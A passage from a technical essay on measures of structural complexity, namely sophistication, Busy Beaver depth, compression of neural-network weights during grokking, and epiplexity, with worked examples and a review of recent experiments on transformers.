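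For the other half, suppose a near-shortest program of m bits prints x within BB(k) steps. We run all the m-bit programs and all the k-bit programs in parallel, listing the outputs of the m-bit programs as they appear and drawing a line under the list each time a k-bit program halts. Since the slowest k-bit program takes BB(k) steps, x appears above the last line. There are at most 2^k lines, so k bits are enough to specify the section of the list that contains x, and that section is a finite set. The resulting two-part code is also short enough. At most 2^(m−j) sections can have 2^j or more members, so specifying a section of that size takes about m − j bits and the index of x within it takes about j, for a total of about m bits.

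This explains why the pi string is deep but not sophisticated. A short program can count to a trillion, so a trillion steps convert to a few dozen bits, and a billion years of computing converts to only slightly more. The Busy Beaver scale therefore removes nearly all the differences in running time that matter in practice.

High sophistication requires running times that no physical computer could reach, because BB(k) grows faster than any computable function. Tromp's 55-bit program prints 65,536 ones, and a slightly longer program in the same language would print 2^65,536 ones. No near-shortest program for a string with 10,000 bits of sophistication could finish within the lifetime of the universe, even with a generous allowance for the theorem's error terms. The slow growth law implies that a fast process starting from shallow material is very unlikely to produce such a string.

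Highly sophisticated strings also have models that most people would not call structure. *m-sophistication* (Bauwens, 2010) defines a close relative of sophistication and shows that if x has k bits of it, the first k bits of Omega are enough to compute a near-optimal model of x. The model therefore consists mainly of information about which programs halt, and two strings that seem unrelated can have the same model.

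### Two searches at once

Finding a shorter program for x improves an estimate of K(x), but finding a smaller model improves an estimate of sophistication only if the combined length of the model and the description of x given the model stays within c bits of K(x). Aaronson and colleagues describe this as two coupled optimisation problems, one over the possible models and the other over ways to specify x given the model.

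Finding a shorter description of a string can raise the estimate of its sophistication, and finding a smaller model can lower it. Suppose a string looks like coin tosses with 10% heads, and our best description has a 50-bit model and a total of 469,036 bits. Someone then discovers a 5,000-bit program that prints the whole string. The 50-bit model no longer qualifies, because its total is far longer than 5,000 bits, and the estimate rises to 5,000 bits. The program then turns out to be a 1,000-bit pseudorandom generator with a 4,000-bit random key. The set of all the generator's outputs is a 1,000-bit model, so the estimate falls to 1,000 bits. We therefore never have a bound that later discoveries can only improve.

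Bauwens proved that no procedure can approximate coarse sophistication or m-sophistication by only raising its estimate or only lowering it, even if we allow an error almost as large as the value itself.

### No proof of high sophistication

A model of x can always consist of x alone, so the sophistication of x is at most its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), plus a constant. A proof that a string has sophistication above 10,000 bits would therefore also prove that its Kolmogorov complexity is above roughly 10,000 bits. Chaitin's theorem shows that a formal theory cannot prove that the Kolmogorov complexity of any string written out in full exceeds a certain limit, which depends on the theory. The theory therefore has a similar limit for proofs about the sophistication of such strings.

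Highly sophisticated strings exist, and we can define one even though nobody could identify it if they saw it. Based on a construction by Antunes and colleagues, it is the first million-bit string, in alphabetical order, that no shorter program can print within BB(900,000) steps.

The brute-force search that can certify logical depth does not avoid this problem. It gives a depth in steps, and we would have to show that no short program runs for longer and then halts to convert those steps into bits.

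### Typical outputs of short programs

Aaronson and colleagues wanted to track the complexity of a simulated cup of coffee as cream mixes into it. Sophistication would not have helped, even if they could have computed it perfectly, because the simulation is a short program that uses random numbers, and they show that such a program almost never produces a sophisticated output.

This argument generalises the one for the biased coin. Given an output x, let S be the set of all outputs about as probable as x. We can specify S with the program and a rough value for the probability, and that value takes a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the length of x. By a counting argument, x is very unlikely to have any regularity that distinguishes it from the other members of S. S is therefore a good model of x, and its description is hardly longer than the program.

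Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) show in *Algorithmic statistics* that if we draw a string at random from a distribution P, the chance that P's description leaves more than c bits of the string's regularity unexplained is at most 2^−c. For 20 bits, that is less than one in a million. They regard whether such exceptions ever occur in the real world as a philosophical question.

The argument can be extended to some trained neural networks, although Aaronson and colleagues do not discuss them. A training run is a program that uses random numbers, and AlphaZero's is short because it needed no human games. The final weights are a typical output of this program, so their sophistication is almost certainly not much more than the program's length. The same limit applies to an untrained copy with random weights. Both networks might therefore have similarly low sophistication, even though only the trained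 one can play.

For a language model, we have to include the training text. If the text is a typical member of some simple set, the program can begin by choosing a random member of that set, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Human writing meets this condition less clearly than AlphaZero's games do, so the inference is weaker for language models. The Busy Beaver theorem separately supports the same conclusion, if some near-shortest program for the weights runs in a physically possible time.

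### Underfitting and overfitting

Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015), in *Two Problems for Sophistication*, go further and suggest that it may be impossible to measure sophistication objectively. They use "sophistication" for a family of measures that includes effective complexity. In their talk *The problem of Sophistication*, they say such a measure should count structural information, have no upper limit, and, like K, change by at most a constant when the reference machine changes.

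Some versions of sophistication fail because they take the first part of the shortest program as the model and count its bits. A universal machine can number the machines it simulates very inefficiently. Bloem and colleagues construct a universal machine on which a model that would normally take 400 bits needs more storage than the observable universe has. K changes only by a constant, because a program can first load a more efficient universal machine. Measuring the model by K(S), as in the definition above, avoids this problem but not the next two.

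Underfitting means that structure ends up in the index. In the extreme case, the model is a universal machine and the index is the shortest program for x, so the model contains nothing specific to x. Most definitions exclude this by requiring models to halt on every input. Bloem and colleagues get around the requirement with an interpreter that runs any program but stops it after a number of steps set by the Ackermann function. This function is computable but grows so fast that the limit only affects programs with extremely long running times. The interpreter always halts, its size is fixed, and for any ordinary string the combined length of the interpreter and index is within a constant of K(x).

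When the interpreter is the model, even the grammar and vocabulary of a long English text go into the index. Bloem and colleagues prove that on some reference machines this model determines the sophistication of every ordinary string. On other machines, the interpreter qualifies as a model once the significance level is high enough to cover its length, perhaps a thousand bits. Only structure that would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to unpack still counts toward sophistication, as the Busy Beaver theorem also implies.

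Overfitting is the opposite error, in which noise ends up in the model. The set that contains only x always has a total close to K(x). Bloem and colleagues show that some universal machines add a constant penalty to the description of every other set. If the penalty is larger than c, no other model qualifies, so the sophistication of x is K(x). A million coin tosses would then have a sophistication of a million bits.

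Both constructions use artificial machines, but the choice of machine still matters for sophistication. K is useful because changing the machine changes its value by at most a constant. Sophistication depends on whether a total is within a constant of K(x), so a change of that size can completely alter the answer. Raising c prevents overfitting, but it also allows the interpreter to count as a model. Bloem and colleagues admit that their case for abandoning the idea is informal, and say they would be happy to be proved wrong.

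### Attempts to repair the definition

Bauwens had already tried to define the measure through running time. Running all programs in parallel gradually settles the leading bits of Omega, and the m-sophistication of x is roughly the number of bits settled by the time a program within c bits of the shortest prints x. It is never much below coarse sophistication or much above ordinary sophistication. Large values are rare, since for a closely related quantity, the chance that a random program prints a string whose value is k or more is at most 2^(1−k). But raising c by a fixed amount can reduce the m-sophistication of some strings by almost their entire length.

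Bédard removes c from the definition. Setting it to zero in the usual definition doesn't work, because a two-part code also encodes where its first part ends. The length of this extra information varies erratically from model to model, so we can learn little about the structure of x from the last few bits of the total length. Bédard therefore counts how many bits of Omega have settled when the shortest program for x halts. This gives every string a single value, which nearly equals its Busy Beaver depth at a significance level of zero. The value is no easier to find, since we would need to know the shortest program, and a slightly longer program might still give a very different answer.

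A third repair, which Antunes and colleagues attribute to Nikolay Vereshchagin, allows only models that can be computed from x by a short program that halts on every input. This is meant to exclude models that consist of information about the halting problem. The resulting measure can be much larger than ordinary sophistication, and in some random experiments high values occur with non-negligible probability. The argument about typical outputs therefore doesn't apply to this measure, but it is still defined in terms of K.

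Aaronson and colleagues think the most promising change is to limit the computing time allowed for producing the model and for using it to specify x. The measure then becomes computable in principle. Their argument about short programs also no longer works, because constructing the set of all outputs with similar probabilities may take far too long.

A time limit alone does not prevent underfitting, because an interpreter that stops within the limit is still a small model. The definition must also either limit the time for finding the index or restrict the models to a narrower family. For an interpreter, finding the index could mean searching through an enormous number of programs. Vereshchagin and Shen mention restricted families and resource limits as attempts to close the "big gap" between this theory and machine learning, and say that much remains to be done. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues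 made a more recent attempt in 2026 with epiplexity, which measures the size of the best model under a limit on computing time.

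## Compressing a network's weights while it learns

Aaronson and colleagues couldn't measure the sophistication of their cup of coffee directly, so they tried a compressor that builds a codebook of repeated patterns and took the codebook's size as an estimate. The results were too noisy to show a trend, so they instead blurred a picture of the cup and measured the size of the compressed file. Ten years later, researchers at Oxford adapted this method to track how the complexity of a neural network's weights changes during training.

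### The coffee automaton

The simulated cup is a square grid of cells, each containing a particle of cream or coffee. At the start, cream fills the top half and coffee fills the bottom half. At each step, the program picks two neighbouring particles of different kinds and swaps them.

Coarse-graining removes fine detail from an object before measuring its complexity. A half-mixed cup of coffee and cream needs this step because most of its detail is random. Aaronson and colleagues replaced each cell of the grid with the average over a small square around it, then sorted the averages into three groups: mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream. They compressed the result with gzip and used the file size as their estimate of complexity. This is a very restricted form of sophistication, in which the model is always the set of grids that produce the same coarse-grained grid.

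The complexity estimate rose and then fell, while the gzip size of the original grid, used to estimate entropy, kept rising. Peak complexity was proportional to the grid's side length, and the time to reach it was proportional to the side length squared, which is the number of particles. Both results matched the researchers' expectations. They thought complexity would develop along only one dimension because each row of the starting state is uniform.

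They also simulated a cup in which the cream particles don't interact. Every particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number of particles can share a cell. This cup's complexity also seemed to rise and fall, but Aaronson and colleagues proved that it stays low. Because the particles move independently, the expected amount of cream in a cell depends only on its row and the time. If the averaging squares are large enough, the actual amounts are almost certainly close to the expected ones. A short program can then calculate the blurred picture from the grid's size and the number of steps. For a 100-by-100 grid after a million steps, those two numbers take about 27 bits.

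The extra complexity came from sorting the averages into groups. Where cream fades smoothly into coffee, the averages in some row lie close to the border between two groups. Tiny random differences put some of the row's cells in one group and some in the other, and gzip has to record the resulting speckled line. Aaronson and colleagues corrected this by using seven groups and, when a cell was one group away from the most common value in its row, changing it to that value. The complexity of the cup with independent particles then stayed nearly flat, while that of the original cup still rose and fell.

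This suggests that the original cup does become complex, although gzip gives only upper bounds and they left the proof as an open problem. The correction also relied on knowing that each row should be nearly uniform. Researchers who coarse-grain a neural network have no such knowledge to check their results against.

### Networks that memorise first and generalise later

Some networks learn their training examples perfectly, keep failing on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly start to get them right. This is called grokking. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) studied it in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* because the long delay makes it easy to compare a network that has memorised with one that has generalised.

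They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do arithmetic modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. Each operation has 12,769 (113²) possible questions. The networks trained on 20% of the questions for addition and multiplication, and 30% for subtraction and division.

Compressing the weights directly with the program bzip2 showed almost no change during training. Most of what the weights contain is noise, left over from their random starting values and from the randomness of training. To remove it, DeMoss and colleagues used the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, which measures how badly the network predicts its training data. A detail counts as noise if removing it hardly changes the loss. They expressed this in the language of rate-distortion theory, which asks how few bits are enough to describe something if we accept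 a certain amount of error:

r(θ) = min { K(θ̂) : |L(θ) − L(θ̂)| < ε }.

Here θ stands for the network's weights, θ̂ for a simplified version, L for the loss and ε for the largest change in loss we accept.

To simplify the weights, they first wrote each matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row, and kept only the strongest patterns. A matrix of 128 by 512 weights contains 65,536 numbers, but ten such patterns need only 6,400. They then rounded the numbers to multiples of a fixed step. If the loss was still within ε of its original value, they compressed the result with bzip2. An automated search varied the number of patterns and the size of the step to find the smallest file. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those made by compressing the weights directly.

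The main experiments used ε = 1, which is a loose tolerance. If the loss is in the usual units, a loss of 1 means that the network typically gives the right answer a probability of about 37%, whereas guessing at random among 113 numbers gives it less than 1%. Other values of ε changed the file sizes but not the overall pattern.

That pattern depended on regularisation, which means pushing a network to stay simple during training. DeMoss and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and their own method, which also adds noise to the weights and penalises weight matrices that take many patterns to describe. In the regularised networks, the compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as the networks began to generalise. The unregularised networks never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high.

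Part of the fall may come from the method itself, because the new penalty favours the kind of matrix that the compression procedure handles well. The result also depends on how good the compression is. Rounding alone gave files about twice as large and did not show the rise and fall for addition and subtraction in networks trained with only weight decay.

DeMoss and colleagues also connect compressed size to a guarantee about new examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

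test error ≤ training error + √( (K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n ),

where K is the complexity of the network and n is the number of training examples. The addition networks had about 2,550 examples, so the guarantee is useful only if the compressed network is smaller than about 5,000 bits. None of the networks was small enough for its guarantee to rule anything out, although those trained with the new method came closest.

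### Networks with binary weights

Later studies estimated the complexity of weights with block decomposition, which looks up small blocks in a table made by running small Turing machines. The table covers 4-by-4 binary blocks, so it suits networks whose weights each have two possible values.

Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, trained 200 such networks at each of five sizes to recognise handwritten digits in 10-by-10-pixel images. They tested how closely the estimated complexity followed the training loss. For comparison, they did the same with block entropy, which depends only on how often each block occurs. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the correlations.

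| Neurons in the two hidden layers | Data | Block decomposition | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | Digits | 0.72–0.81 | 0.45–0.53 |
| 32 and 16 | Digits | 0.90–0.92 | 0.69–0.74 |
| 128 and 64 | Digits | 0.91 | 0.85–0.87 |
| 32 and 16 | Random | 0.72–0.77 | 0.76–0.80 |

The last row is a control with random inputs and labels, so the networks could only memorise. Block decomposition lost its advantage there, and Sakabe and colleagues conclude that it responds to real structure in the data.

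However, its correlation with the loss was still above 0.7 when there was no structure to learn. A high correlation is not surprising, because complexity and loss both tend to fall during training and the researchers smoothed and rescaled the curves before comparing them. The gap between block decomposition and entropy is better evidence, but it shrinks as the networks grow and was already small for the largest one, which had only about 22,000 weights. The journal version, *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (2026), covers more data sets and network shapes. It reports that block decomposition "generally" correlated more strongly, whereas the earlier version found this consistently.

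### Networks with ordinary weights

Most networks have fractional weights, which the table can't handle directly. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026), Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues introduced QuBD, which converts these weights to binary. It usually rounds each weight to one of 256 levels, which gives an 8-bit number. It collects the first bit of every weight into one binary grid, the second bits into another, and so on. It then applies block decomposition to each of these eight grids, called bit-planes, and adds up the results. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report the total as a percentage of the total for random weights.

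The networks had 0.6 to 13.7 million weights and learned to classify small pictures of clothing. With more training examples, they became more accurate and their complexity fell, to about 5% of its starting value for the largest network. Complexity rose again when a network began to overfit, improving on its training examples but getting worse on new ones. Gzip and block decomposition of the weights' signs did not follow learning in this way. But gzip also gave clearer results when it compressed each bit-plane separately, so much of the improvement may come from splitting up the bits rather than from the table of Turing machines.

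Bakhtiarifard and colleagues repeated the grokking experiment with arithmetic modulo 97. The network memorised its training examples within a few epochs (passes through the training data) and generalised after about 1,000. Its complexity stayed high until then and fell afterwards. Unlike DeMoss and colleagues, they found no clear rise at the start, because the two groups define complexity differently. QuBD counts noise, so a network with random weights starts near the maximum. Under the loss-based method, which ignores noise, an untrained network starts with low complexity because it is only guessing, and removing almost all the detail in its weights has little effect on the loss.

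In language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to a billion weights, the complexity of the first bits hardly changed while the loss was falling, and dropped only after the loss had levelled off. At least in these models, the measure did not track learning for most of the period when they were improving fastest.

### Which bits contain the structure

The first bits of a weight give its approximate value, and the last bits give the fine detail. In 100 image models with up to 100 million weights, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found that only the higher bit-planes, which hold the first bits of every weight, were less complex than those of random weights. When they split the weights of five image models into 16 bit-planes, the reduction in complexity was mainly in the top five, and the lower planes looked random. These models also kept most of their accuracy when the researchers rounded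 the weights to between four and six bits, which suggests that the lower bits are mostly noise.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on how the method treats extreme weights. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues normally limit the most extreme 0.1% of weights to a maximum or minimum value before rounding. With this limit, the median complexity of the first bit-plane across the 100 models was 89% of the random value. It was 78% when they limited only the most extreme 0.01%, and 35% with no limit. They did not describe any such limit in the first version of the paper.

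A few very large weights can cause this difference by stretching the range that the 256 levels have to cover. Most of the other weights then fall into a few neighbouring levels and often share the same first bit, which makes the bit-plane look simple. The choice of levels can therefore hide complexity, whereas a poor choice of groups in the coffee automaton created complexity that wasn't there.

The arrangement of the weights matters less, as long as the weights of each small image filter stay together. Other arrangements that kept them together changed the results by at most 1.6 percentage points, while separating them changed one model's result by up to 12.5 points.

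Large networks also use up the blocks in the table, the same problem that made block decomposition's value for the fair string far too low. The table has only 65,536 different blocks, and Bakhtiarifard and colleagues calculate that a random bit-plane contains 90% of them once the network has about 2.4 million weights. For a random bit-plane of 100 million bits, block decomposition would give only about 3.7 million bits, even if every block had a table value of 50 bits.

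QuBD totals for large networks are therefore not upper bounds on K, although Bakhtiarifard and colleagues present them that way. They are better understood as a test of how far a network's small blocks differ from those in random weights.

### What the size of the weights leaves out

In the grokking experiments, the length of each compressed file plus the length of the decompressor is an upper bound on K for the simplified weights. But a program that repeats the training run would probably be much shorter than these files, both after memorisation and after generalisation. The rise and fall in file length therefore reflects a change in the regularities that this procedure can find, and K may hardly have changed.

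The formula that DeMoss and colleagues start from would not show the fall either. It allows θ̂ to be any network with nearly the same training loss, however different its weights are. A network that has memorised the training data and one that has generalised both have a training loss close to zero, so the formula gives them nearly the same value. The researchers' procedure can distinguish the two networks only because it restricts the search to simplified versions of each network's own weights.

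This restriction makes the result depend on how a network stores what it has learned. We can reorder the neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, without changing the network's answers. The transformers in the grokking experiments have 512 such neurons in each layer, and specifying their order can take almost 3,900 bits. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have files of different sizes.

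Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, had already tried a measure that depends more on the function. They moved in a straight line from one input to another and checked whether the output also changed along a straight line. They used many such pairs to estimate how many separate linear rules the network was using. This number fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation in three small tasks, including addition modulo 31. The measure still depends partly on the network's internal organisation, because they had to start from the first hidden layer to get informative results. In a task that compared two strings of five bits, the number also rose from about 15 to 20 after the network had generalised, before falling again. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network was switching between two correct methods, one with three rules for each pair of bits and one with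 four.

Compressed size is also a poor guide to running time. In the grokking experiments, the network that generalised had trained for many more steps than the one that had only memorised, yet its compressed file was smaller. Compressed size doesn't indicate how long a standard transformer takes to answer a question either, because the transformer performs the same number of operations whether its weights compress well or badly.

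A fall in a network's compressed size might help researchers notice when it stops memorising and finds a general rule, although the best evidence for this comes from small networks doing arithmetic. The most serious limitation for AI alignment is that compressed size doesn't show whether the rule is the one they wanted. For example, if a network has learned to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, and we shift its output weights by one place, it will always output a + b + 1, but its weights will compress to almost exactly the same size.

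## Epiplexity: the structure a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues prove that simply adding a time limit to sophistication gives every string roughly the same tiny value, because a small interpreter with a timer always qualifies as the model. In January 2026 they introduced epiplexity, a measure that avoids this problem. It applies to data rather than to a network's weights, and its value depends on how much computing the observer can do.

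### The shortest description within a time limit

Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity for a random source X, such as a process that produces data sets, instead of for a single string. A model of the source is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible output. Within a time limit T, the program must be able to calculate the probability of any output we give it, and also to generate random outputs with those probabilities. Among all the programs that meet the limit, we choose the one that gives the shortest two-part code on average:

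P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode an output using the program's probabilities. The two measures are the two parts of this minimum:

- epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|
- time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))].

Epiplexity is the size of the best model that runs within the time limit, and time-bounded entropy is the number of bits that remain unpredictable under that model.

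A model must be able to calculate probabilities quickly, which excludes the interpreter. It would have to calculate how often random programs print a given string, and that generally means running an enormous number of them. The definition also uses the exact minimum, so there is no significance level to choose. But when two very different models have almost equal totals, the choice of programming language can shift those totals by a few bits and change which model counts.

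A source that always emits the pi string shows how the time limit works. The table uses the same illustrative programs as before.

| Time limit (steps) | Best model | Epiplexity (bits) | Time-bounded entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10¹⁰ | Fair coin | about 30 | 1,000,000 |
| 10¹⁰ to 10¹² | Formula with fast multiplication | 20,000 | 0 |
| Above 10¹² | Simple formula | 500 | 0 |

The digits are noise to an observer with little time. Given more time, the observer can calculate them with a long program, and given still more, with a short one. Raising the time limit can never increase the total of the two columns, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. Epiplexity can rise or fall as the limit increases, but for a fair coin it stays at about 30 bits at every limit.

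### Pseudorandom data as noise

Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy together describe the output of a pseudorandom generator as it appears to an observer with limited computing time, but Kolmogorov complexity and the depth measures do not.

Suppose a generator stretches a random key of k bits into n bits. Suppose also that every fast test accepts the generator's output at most ε more often than it accepts coin tosses. "Fast" means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with this limit,

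H > n − 2 − nε and S ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. If n is a million and ε is one in a billion, the term nε is only a thousandth of a bit. The output therefore has almost the maximum possible entropy and almost no epiplexity. Its Shannon entropy is at most k bits, which might be 256.

The proof turns any fast model P into a test that a string passes if P gives it at least 2^t times the probability that coin tosses would. At most one string in 2^t can pass, because P's probabilities add up to 1. If the generator's outputs passed with probability greater than 2^(-t) + ε, the test would break the generator. Adding up these limits over all values of t shows that P saves, on average, at most about 1 + nε bits compared with writing the string out. The fair-coin model is always available, so the best total length for the program and the encoded string is at most n bits plus a constant. The string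 takes up nearly all of that, which leaves at most about nε bits plus a constant for the program.

The theorem depends on the key being random. If the key is fixed and the source always emits the same string, a fast program can include the key. Epiplexity is then roughly the length of the generator plus 256 bits, and the entropy is zero, although a learner without the key has no realistic way to find that program. This is possible because the definition limits the time taken to run the best program but not the time taken to find it. Epiplexity therefore formally measures the structure that a limited program can contain, which may be more than a limited learner could discover.

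### How much structure the theory guarantees

Finzi and colleagues also prove that, if one-way functions exist, there is a sequence of sources whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the output. A one-way function is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and pseudorandom generators exist exactly when such functions do.

The proof uses a family of functions, each with a secret m-bit key, whose values look random to any fast observer without the key. The source fixes one key, picks a random input, and emits the input followed by the function's value. A model that contains the key can predict that value perfectly. Any fast model can do well for only a tiny fraction of the keys, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish the functions from random ones. There are only about 2m programs of up to log₂ m bits, too few to cover all the keys. At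 least one key must therefore need a model longer than log₂ m bits, although the proof does not identify which one.

This guarantee is very weak. The logarithm of a trillion is about 40, and doubling the length of the data adds only one to it. Estimates based on scaling laws, published formulas that predict how well a language model will do from its size and the amount of training text, are much larger. The version that Finzi and colleagues use implies that doubling the text multiplies its estimated epiplexity by about 1.6, given ample computing power. For a trillion tokens (the characters or pieces of words that a model reads), the estimate is tens of billions of bits.

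The logarithmic figure is a proven lower bound for a specially constructed source. The figure for text is an estimate of the size of a trained network, and a much shorter program might do as well within the same time. So the theory does not yet prove that text has so much structure, or explain why it should.

### From a loss curve to a number of bits

Since nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. The size of a network's stored weights can greatly overstate how much the network has learned, especially when a large network is trained on little data, so they instead estimate the length of a code for the training run that produced the weights.

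The simpler of their two methods is prequential coding, which codes each training example with the model as it stands before training on that example. Imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first example, Z₀, using the untrained network's probabilities, which takes log₂(1/P₀(Z₀)) bits. The receiver decodes it, and both then train on it in exactly the same way, so their networks remain identical. They repeat this for all M examples. The receiver ends up with both the data and the trained network, for a total of

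Σ log₂(1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ)) bits.

To estimate the size of the network alone, we subtract the number of bits the data would take if both already had the final network, P_M. This uses a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, that the complexity of two objects together is about that of the first plus that of the second given the first. The result is

|P| ≈ Σ [ log₂(1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ)) − log₂(1/P_M(Zᵢ)) ].

The first term in the brackets is the loss on an example when the network first sees it, and the second is the final network's loss on the same example. If we plot the loss during training, the sum is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

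For example, suppose the loss after t tokens is

2 + 3·exp(−t/1,000,000) bits per token.

The loss starts at 5 bits per token and approaches 2. The area above 2 is 3 × 1,000,000, or 3 million bits, which is about 375 kilobytes. If training lasts for ten million tokens, sending everything takes about 23 million bits. Encoding the data with the final network would take about 20 million of those, and the remaining 3 million are the estimate of the network's size. If training stops after one million tokens, the final loss is about 3.1 bits per token and the estimate is about 790,000 bits.

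If the loss reached 2 a thousand times faster, the estimate would be 3,000 bits, and if it never fell below 5, the estimate would be zero. Trivial data and noise therefore both score low, as *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) explains. A high score requires a loss that keeps falling substantially for a long time.

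A loss curve can also fall slowly because the training is inefficient. If a badly chosen setting makes the network learn at half the speed, the area doubles even though the final network is no better. Finzi and colleagues therefore train networks of many sizes, tune the settings, and choose the combination that gives the shortest two-part code within the time limit. For a network with N weights, D training tokens and a data set of 𝒟 tokens, they count the time as about

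6ND + 2N𝒟 operations.

The first term covers training, because the receiver has to repeat the training run to obtain the network. The second covers using the network on the data. The practical estimate therefore accounts for learning, which narrows the gap between what a program can contain and what a learner can find.

The subtraction step is not rigorous, so most of the experiments below use a second method, requential coding, which usually gives smaller estimates but ranks data sets similarly. Both methods need at least one full training run. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither naturally provides a per-batch signal that takes little compute and could guide training directly.

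### Three rules for a row of cells

Finzi and colleagues first tested the measure on data from elementary cellular automata. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and each takes only eight bits to specify.

The researchers trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells from the same row 48 steps earlier. For a data set of 100 million output cells, they measured only the information in the later row given the earlier one. All three rules tested require the same amount of work to simulate.

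| Rule | Behaviour | Loss during training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repetitive | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Does not improve | Almost none | Maximum |
| 54 | Complex moving patterns | Falls slowly | High | Medium |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps, the reversals cancel out and the row is the original shifted 48 places, which a transformer can learn easily. Under rule 30, the later row looks random to the transformers. Rule 54 produces patterns that a transformer can partly predict, and its predictions improve with training.

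The three results match most people's intuition about which rule is the most interesting. Shannon entropy would not separate the rules this way, because under each rule the earlier row completely determines the later one, so no entropy remains once we know the earlier row.

The results are for transformers, but the formal definition allows any program. A short ordinary program could simulate 48 steps of 64 cells without error in 3,072 cell updates, which is far less work than even the smallest transformer in the experiment does to predict a row. Under the formal definition, all three rules would then have low epiplexity and no entropy within the time these transformers used. Finzi and colleagues list the restriction to one type of network among their sources of error, and expect such errors to rarely change the order of data sets whose estimates clearly differ, but removing the restriction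 here would erase almost all of the differences between the rules.

The epiplexity paper also mentions that the definition can be limited to the models that a given training procedure can reach. The experiments make sense with that restriction. A developer who wants to know what a transformer will learn might even prefer the restricted definition, since a short program is little help if training never finds it.

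### Chess games with the board first or last

Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes if we rearrange data in a simple way, because a short program can undo the rearrangement. But language models predict text from left to right, and some data is much harder to predict in one direction than in the other. Finzi and colleagues prove a version of this for functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. For a fast observer, predicting the input and then the output leaves fewer unpredictable bits than predicting the output and then the input, and the gap eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. In an experiment with eight steps of rule 30, a transformer reached the lowest possible loss when it predicted the later row from the earlier one, but its loss stayed above the minimum in the opposite direction.

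A more natural example uses games from the chess website Lichess. One version of the data listed the moves of each game and then the final position of the pieces. The other gave the final position first. Working out the position from the moves only requires following the pieces around the board. With the position first, the model has to predict moves that will lead to it.

The researchers trained models with 1 million to 160 million weights on about five billion tokens. The version with the board first had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. The difference disappeared at the smallest compute budgets, probably because the models then learned only superficial patterns that both versions share.

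The formal definition again allows programs to do more than these models can. A program could move the board to the other end of the text, use the better model for that order, and assign a probability to the whole game. This would add a few bits to the program and little to its running time, so the total of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy is almost the same for both versions. The measured difference arises because a standard language model has to predict each token from the ones before it.

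Finzi and colleagues then trained models with 10 million weights further on two new tasks, using 50,000 examples for each. One task was solving difficult chess puzzles, and the other was sorting positions into nine categories by which side was winning and by how much. The model that had trained with the board first was about equally good at the puzzles and significantly better at judging positions. The researchers think it had learned a richer internal picture of the board.

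Part of this advantage may have a simpler explanation. Each example in the judging task begins with a board, as in the board-first data. The other model's training data showed a board only at the end of a game, so that model was never trained to use a written position to predict anything else. The advantage disappeared on the puzzles, which consist of moves, a format familiar to both models.

According to Su and colleagues, it was still largely untested whether data with higher epiplexity generally lead to better performance on new kinds of tasks. Finzi and colleagues also note that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with a particular task. The same caution applies to alignment, because text that teaches a model to translate could have exactly the same epiplexity as text that teaches it to deceive.

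### Models larger than the program that made the data

Finzi and colleagues argue that a simple process can require a complex model when the observer cannot see everything the process used, because the model then has to do more than imitate the process. They borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer has to work backwards from the clues.

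Their main test of this used Markov chains, which choose each symbol at random with probabilities that depend only on the previous symbol. With eight symbols, the probabilities form a table with eight rows, one for each previous symbol. Every training example had its own random table, followed by a sequence generated from it. The researchers removed zero to eight rows of the table before showing it to the transformer.

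If the whole table is visible, the model only has to look up the right row. If the whole table is hidden, the model has to estimate the probabilities from the symbols so far. If some rows are hidden, it has to do both. The final losses matched the theoretical values for a model that does both, and the transformers learned to look up rows before they learned to estimate the missing ones. Estimated epiplexity was higher with some rows hidden than with none or all hidden.

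The program that generates the data has the complete table, so it never estimates anything. The transformer has therefore learned a procedure that the generating program doesn't contain. A hand-written program could combine the two skills in a few dozen lines, so what the transformer learned need not be much longer than the generating program. But the hand-written program would also be longest when only some rows are hidden, which supports the order that Finzi and colleagues found.

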